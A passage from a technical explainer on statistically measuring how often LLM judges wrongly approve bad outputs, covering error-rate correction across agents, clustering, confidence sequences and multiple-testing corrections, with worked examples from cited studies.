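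An AI grader's FAR can depend heavily on which model produced the outputs. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, then had the same models judge the answers without an answer key. As mentioned earlier, Qwen2.5-72B's FAR in mathematics rose from 32% on wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B to 83% on those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the stronger model's mistakes were not simply on harder problems.

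The stronger models' mistakes were more convincing because these models tended to build a coherent argument on an early mistake, while weak models often contradicted themselves. Even GPT-4o was only slightly more useful than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B for filtering the strongest models' answers. Current judges are probably better, but the models they judge have probably improved too.

Judges approved more of the right answers on easy problems than on hard ones, but their FAR showed no clear trend with difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so a judge that gets a hard problem wrong may reject a right answer. On the hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained such a mistake. An evaluator who sorted outputs only by difficulty could therefore miss a large change in FAR between models.

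The natural check is to calculate FAR separately for each source model, task and range of lengths. This won't catch every problem, because judges may respond to features that nobody thought to sort by. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), four judges compared responses on five criteria and also gave an overall verdict. The criterion scores left between 26% and 91% of the variation in the overall verdicts unexplained, depending on the judge and its settings.

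Taking a majority vote over repeated calls can make the instability worse. If a grader approves 40% of one kind of bad output and 60% of another, a majority vote of nine independent calls would approve 27% of the first kind and 73% of the second.

### Carrying error rates from one agent to another

Developers often measure a judge's error rates once and then use them to correct the scores of several AI agents. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, calculate how far this can go wrong. Let TAR₀, FAR₀ and J₀ be the judge's rates on the labelled outputs, and TAR_a and FAR_a its rates on a new agent's outputs. With unlimited data, the corrected score differs from the true pass rate θ by

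error = [ θ·(TAR_a − TAR₀) + (1 − θ)·(FAR_a − FAR₀) ] / J₀

Suppose the judge's FAR is 32% on a weak model's answers and 83% on a strong model's, as in the study by Zhou and colleagues, and its TAR is 95% on both. If the strong model is right 70% of the time, the judge approves 91% of its answers. Correcting this score with the weak model's error rates gives (0.914 − 0.32)/0.63, or 94%, which is further from the true 70% than the uncorrected score. The error of 24 points matches the formula (0.3 × 0.51/0.63).

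Ranking agents by corrected scores is safe only if the errors in those scores are similar for all agents. If two agents have true pass rates of 70% and 65%, the ranking reverses when the second agent's error exceeds the first's by more than 5 points.

Error rates do vary this much in practice. Ameur and colleagues cite, but did not rerun, an earlier analysis of three judges of web-browsing agents, in which TAR was 84% to 88% on the shortest third of runs and 18% to 48% on the longest. Correcting each agent's score with labels from the other agents produced errors from −19 to +10 points. Length itself may not be the cause, since long runs may differ in other ways.

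Their protocol has six main steps:

1. Define the tasks that the conclusion is about, and keep the result of each one rather than only the averages.
2. Have people label a random sample of each agent's outputs, in which every output has a known chance of selection above some minimum.
3. Check that the labels cover every kind of output the agent produces, and that the judge can tell good from bad within each kind.
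4. If there is a random sample of the agent's own outputs, use it to estimate the agent's score. Without one, correct the judge's verdicts only where the check in step 3 succeeds, and otherwise report a range.
5. Direct a second round of labelling towards the outputs whose quality is hardest to predict.
6. Report an interval for each agent's score and all the ranks that the data allow, not a single ranking.

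The estimate in step 4 is close to prediction-powered inference, but it starts by predicting each output's quality from the judge's verdict and features such as length. It also allows outputs to have unequal chances of selection. Each selected output is weighted by the inverse of its chance, so one with a 5% chance counts as 20 outputs. Dividing the weighted number of bad outputs approved by the weighted number of all bad outputs gives an estimate of FAR.

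In a simulation with four agents, correcting all the scores with the same pair of error rates left errors of up to 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. When the correction used random samples of each agent's outputs, the average error was below 0.3 points for every agent.

An alternative is to measure error rates separately for each kind of output, but this takes a lot of labels. Ameur and colleagues divided outputs into 48 kinds by length, task and use of tools. The kinds with enough labels made up only 21% of the outputs of interest when there were 600 labels in total, and 81% when there were 4,800. Even with 4,800 labels, the typical error was 7.7 points, compared with about 2 points from labelling a random 12% of the outputs. The evidence for the protocol comes mostly from simulations like these, which treat the human labels as correct, and the researchers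 have not yet tried it with live judges.

### J and ΔJ as warning signs

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, proposes two simple checks before anyone trusts a corrected comparison between models. One is the acceptance gap J on each model's outputs, and the other is ΔJ, the difference between those two gaps. When both models' scores are corrected with the same error rates, the estimated difference between models A and B is

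θ_A − θ_B = (p_A − p_B) / J

A small J magnifies errors here too. Dividing by a positive J can't change the sign of the difference between two models' scores, so if the wrong model scores higher before correction, its lead is larger afterwards.

Fiedler found such a case in MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions. Two judges read the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with the final answers removed, and decided whether it led to the right answer. On the biology questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The estimates below are Gemma's score minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

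| | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| J on Gemma's answers | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| J on Qwen's answers | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Uncorrected difference | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ with labels for both models | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The difference between the uncorrected scores already had the wrong sign, and the shared correction roughly doubled or tripled it. The 95% intervals from the shared correction lay entirely below zero, so the wrong conclusion looked statistically significant. Using each model's own error rates avoided this false confidence, but the intervals were about 100 points wide. PPI++ gave the right direction but overstated Gemma's lead.

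Both checks clearly indicated a problem, since J was close to zero on Gemma's answers and the intervals for ΔJ excluded zero for both judges. But ΔJ does not show whether a judge has become more lenient. Mistral Large approved about 65% of Gemma's wrong answers and 60% of Qwen's, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the difference in J came from right answers, where it approved 75% of Gemma's and 99% of Qwen's.

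ΔJ can also be zero when leniency has changed. Suppose a judge's TAR rises from 0.80 to 0.85 and its FAR from 0.30 to 0.35. J stays at 0.50, but a correction with the old rates would make the score 10 points too high. An interval for ΔJ that includes zero also doesn't prove that a shared correction is safe. On the mathematics questions, the intervals for ΔJ included zero, but with Mistral Large the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was actually 0.3 points ahead, and the interval for that gap again excluded zero.

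Fiedler recommends reporting both error rates and J for each model, with intervals, as well as ΔJ. When J is low or ΔJ clearly differs from zero, he advises making a weaker claim rather than choosing the estimator that gives the most convenient answer.

### Outputs that share a prompt, document or template

A representative sample can still contain less information than its size suggests. Suppose an evaluation set has 1,000 outputs, ten for each of 100 prompts, and verdicts on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3. The formula for effective sample size from the first section gives

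n_eff = 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 1,000 / 3.7 ≈ 270

If the grader approves 85% of the outputs, the 95% margin of error is 4.3 percentage points rather than 2.2. Collecting 100 answers per prompt instead of ten would raise the effective sample size only to 326, so adding prompts helps much more than collecting more answers to the existing ones.

Only the bad outputs count toward FAR, and these often come from a minority of the prompts. If 400 of the 1,000 outputs are bad and all 400 come from 40 prompts, then with the same correlation they provide about as much information as 108 independent bad outputs.

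Prompts can also be related to each other. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that developers often write safety prompts from a modest number of templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1 between them, the set is as informative as a set of independent prompts 29% of its size. The paper also describes an unclear count in Anthropic's report that its Claude 2 model had given a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't work out what share of the 1,640 responses was harmful.

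Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that doesn't require a separate estimate of the correlation. Let s be a verdict (1 for approval, 0 for rejection), s̄ the average and n the number of verdicts. Then

SE_clustered = √[ SE² + (1/n²)·Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) ]

where SE is the ordinary standard error and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different verdicts from the same cluster, such as a prompt or document. Verdicts that tend to fall on the same side of the average make the sum positive and the standard error larger. Another method, available in the software library *evalci* (2026), is to resample whole clusters at random many times and see how much the result varies. A large gap between the ordinary and clustered standard errors shows that the clusters matter.

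These methods need a reasonable number of clusters. *GYROval* (2026) cites a minimum of about 50 and warns that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test at the 5% level gives false alarms 8% to 12% of the time. In simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

The clustered formula also fails when a grader approves none of the known-bad outputs, because both terms are then zero. A cautious evaluator can count each prompt once. With 1,000 known-bad outputs from 100 prompts and no approvals, this gives an upper bound on FAR of 3%, compared with 0.3% if every output is counted separately.

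### Checking the results every day

An ordinary significance test allows a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it is run. If a team tests a new batch of outputs every day and the grader's FAR is exactly at the tolerance, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Testing the accumulated total each day lowers this chance, because the tests share data, but still leaves it above 5%. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 evaluations of 3,000 tasks each and recalculated an ordinary 95% interval for the agent's success rate after every task. In 46.5% of the evaluations, the interval excluded the true value at some point.

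A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that allows for unlimited looks. With 95% confidence, all the intervals contain the true value, so the team can check whenever it likes and stop when the answer is clear. The method works like a series of bets against a proposed value of FAR. To test whether a grader's FAR is at most 10%, start with a stake of 1 and multiply it after each known-bad output:

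- by 2.8 if the grader approves it
- by 0.8 if the grader rejects it.

If the FAR is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the stake does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs. If the grader approves 5 of the first 12 outputs, the stake is 2.8⁵ × 0.8⁷, or about 36, so the evaluator can conclude that the FAR is above 10%. The confidence sequence consists of every FAR that such bets have not yet ruled out. Ameur and colleagues use bets of several sizes in both directions to rule out values that are too high as well as too low.

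In their simulation, the confidence sequence contained the true success rate throughout the evaluation in 99.5% of cases. At any one time, though, its interval is wider than an ordinary confidence interval. The guarantee also requires the true success rate to stay constant, so the evaluator should start a new sequence if the provider updates the grader or the mix of tasks changes.

### Testing many graders or subsets

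Testing many graders raises the chance of a false alarm, as checking every day does. If 20 graders all have an FAR exactly at the tolerance, independent tests at the 5% level would flag at least one 64% of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For confidence sequences, Ameur and colleagues likewise divide the error rate among the agents.

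Holm's method gives the same protection and detects more. It compares the smallest of K p-values with 0.05/K, the next with 0.05/(K − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more permissive, because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the graders flagged, not the chance of any false alarm. It finds the largest rank i whose p-value is at most 0.05·i/K and flags every grader up to that rank. Suppose tests of five graders give p-values of 0.002, 0.011, 0.020, 0.035 and 0.30:

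| Method | Graders flagged as too lenient |
|---|---|
| No correction | 4 |
| Bonferroni | 1 |
| Holm | 2 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 4 |

Holm's method suits a decision to withdraw a grader. Benjamini–Hochberg is reasonable for choosing which graders to examine more closely.

The correction must cover every test the evaluator ran, including those left out of the final report. This is especially important when the evaluator compares subsets to find where the grader is weakest. If a grader's true FAR is 10% on each of 20 subsets, and each subset has 50 bad outputs, the highest measured FAR will be 18% or more about 70% of the time. Evaluators can guard against this by finding the worst subset in one half of the data and testing it in the other half.

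Certifying several graders also takes more data. The earlier figure of 59 known-bad outputs for a 5% limit applies to one grader. To certify 20 graders at once with the same confidence, each must approve none of 117 known-bad outputs.

Evaluations often need corrections for both clustering and multiple tests. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on ten software tasks from each of 40 code repositories. Tests that treated the tasks as independent produced a false difference in 18.8% of the simulations. Clustering by repository and using Holm's method reduced this to 3.5%.

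### The tests compared

More data can reduce random error, but it can't make a test valid when its assumptions are false. *CyclicJudge* (2026) points out that leniency does not average out over more outputs. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) notes that graders may agree only because of shared training or because they have seen the same test questions. The table lists each test's main assumption and most common failure. All the significance tests and intervals also need the corrections for clustering and repeated testing described above.

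| Test | What it needs | What it assumes | What it can conclude | Commonest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals compared with the number of good outputs | Approval rate and the true pass rate | The pass rate is right for this set | A minimum FAR | Misses lenient graders when most outputs are good |
| Known-bad outputs | Outputs that are certainly bad, with good ones as controls | They resemble real mistakes | FAR, with an upper bound | The errors are too easy, or some outputs are not really bad |
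| Two subsets | Approval rates and different known pass rates | The same TAR and FAR in both subsets | FAR, TAR and J | One subset contains more convincing mistakes |
| Labelled random sample | Human labels for outputs from ordinary use | The labels are correct | FAR in ordinary use | Too few bad outputs, or doubtful labels |
| Corrected score | Verdicts and a labelled sample | Rogan–Gladen: the same error rates in both sets. PPI: the same population | The true pass rate | Low J, or error rates from another model's outputs |
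| McNemar's test and Cochran's Q | Several graders' verdicts on the same outputs | Outputs are independent | Whether some graders approve more than others | All the graders are equally lenient |
| Rasch severity | Scores on overlapping sets of outputs | Graders distinguish quality equally well | Severity relative to the panel | A rubber stamp looks like a discerning but lenient grader |
| Dispersion over repeated calls | Several calls per output | Calls are independent if approval ignores the output | Whether approval depends on the output | The grader responds to length or style, not quality |
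| Error rates from repeated calls | Usually five or more calls per output | J is positive and the model of correlation is right | An estimate of FAR | Consistent false approvals look like good outputs |
| Incompatible answers | Several answers to questions with one right answer | Reliable matching of equivalent answers | A minimum FAR | The model gives the same wrong answer every time |
| Logical alarm | Several graders' verdicts on the same outputs | Each output has a correct label | At least one grader misses the requirement | No alarm when the graders share their leniency |
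| Dawid–Skene and Hui–Walter | Verdicts from three graders, or from two graders on two populations | Conditional independence, and for Hui–Walter stable error rates | An estimate of each grader's FAR | Shared false approvals look like good outputs |
| Bounds from a trusted grader | Labelled evidence of that grader's TAR | Its TAR is no lower on the new set | A minimum FAR for another grader | The trusted grader rejects more good outputs than before |
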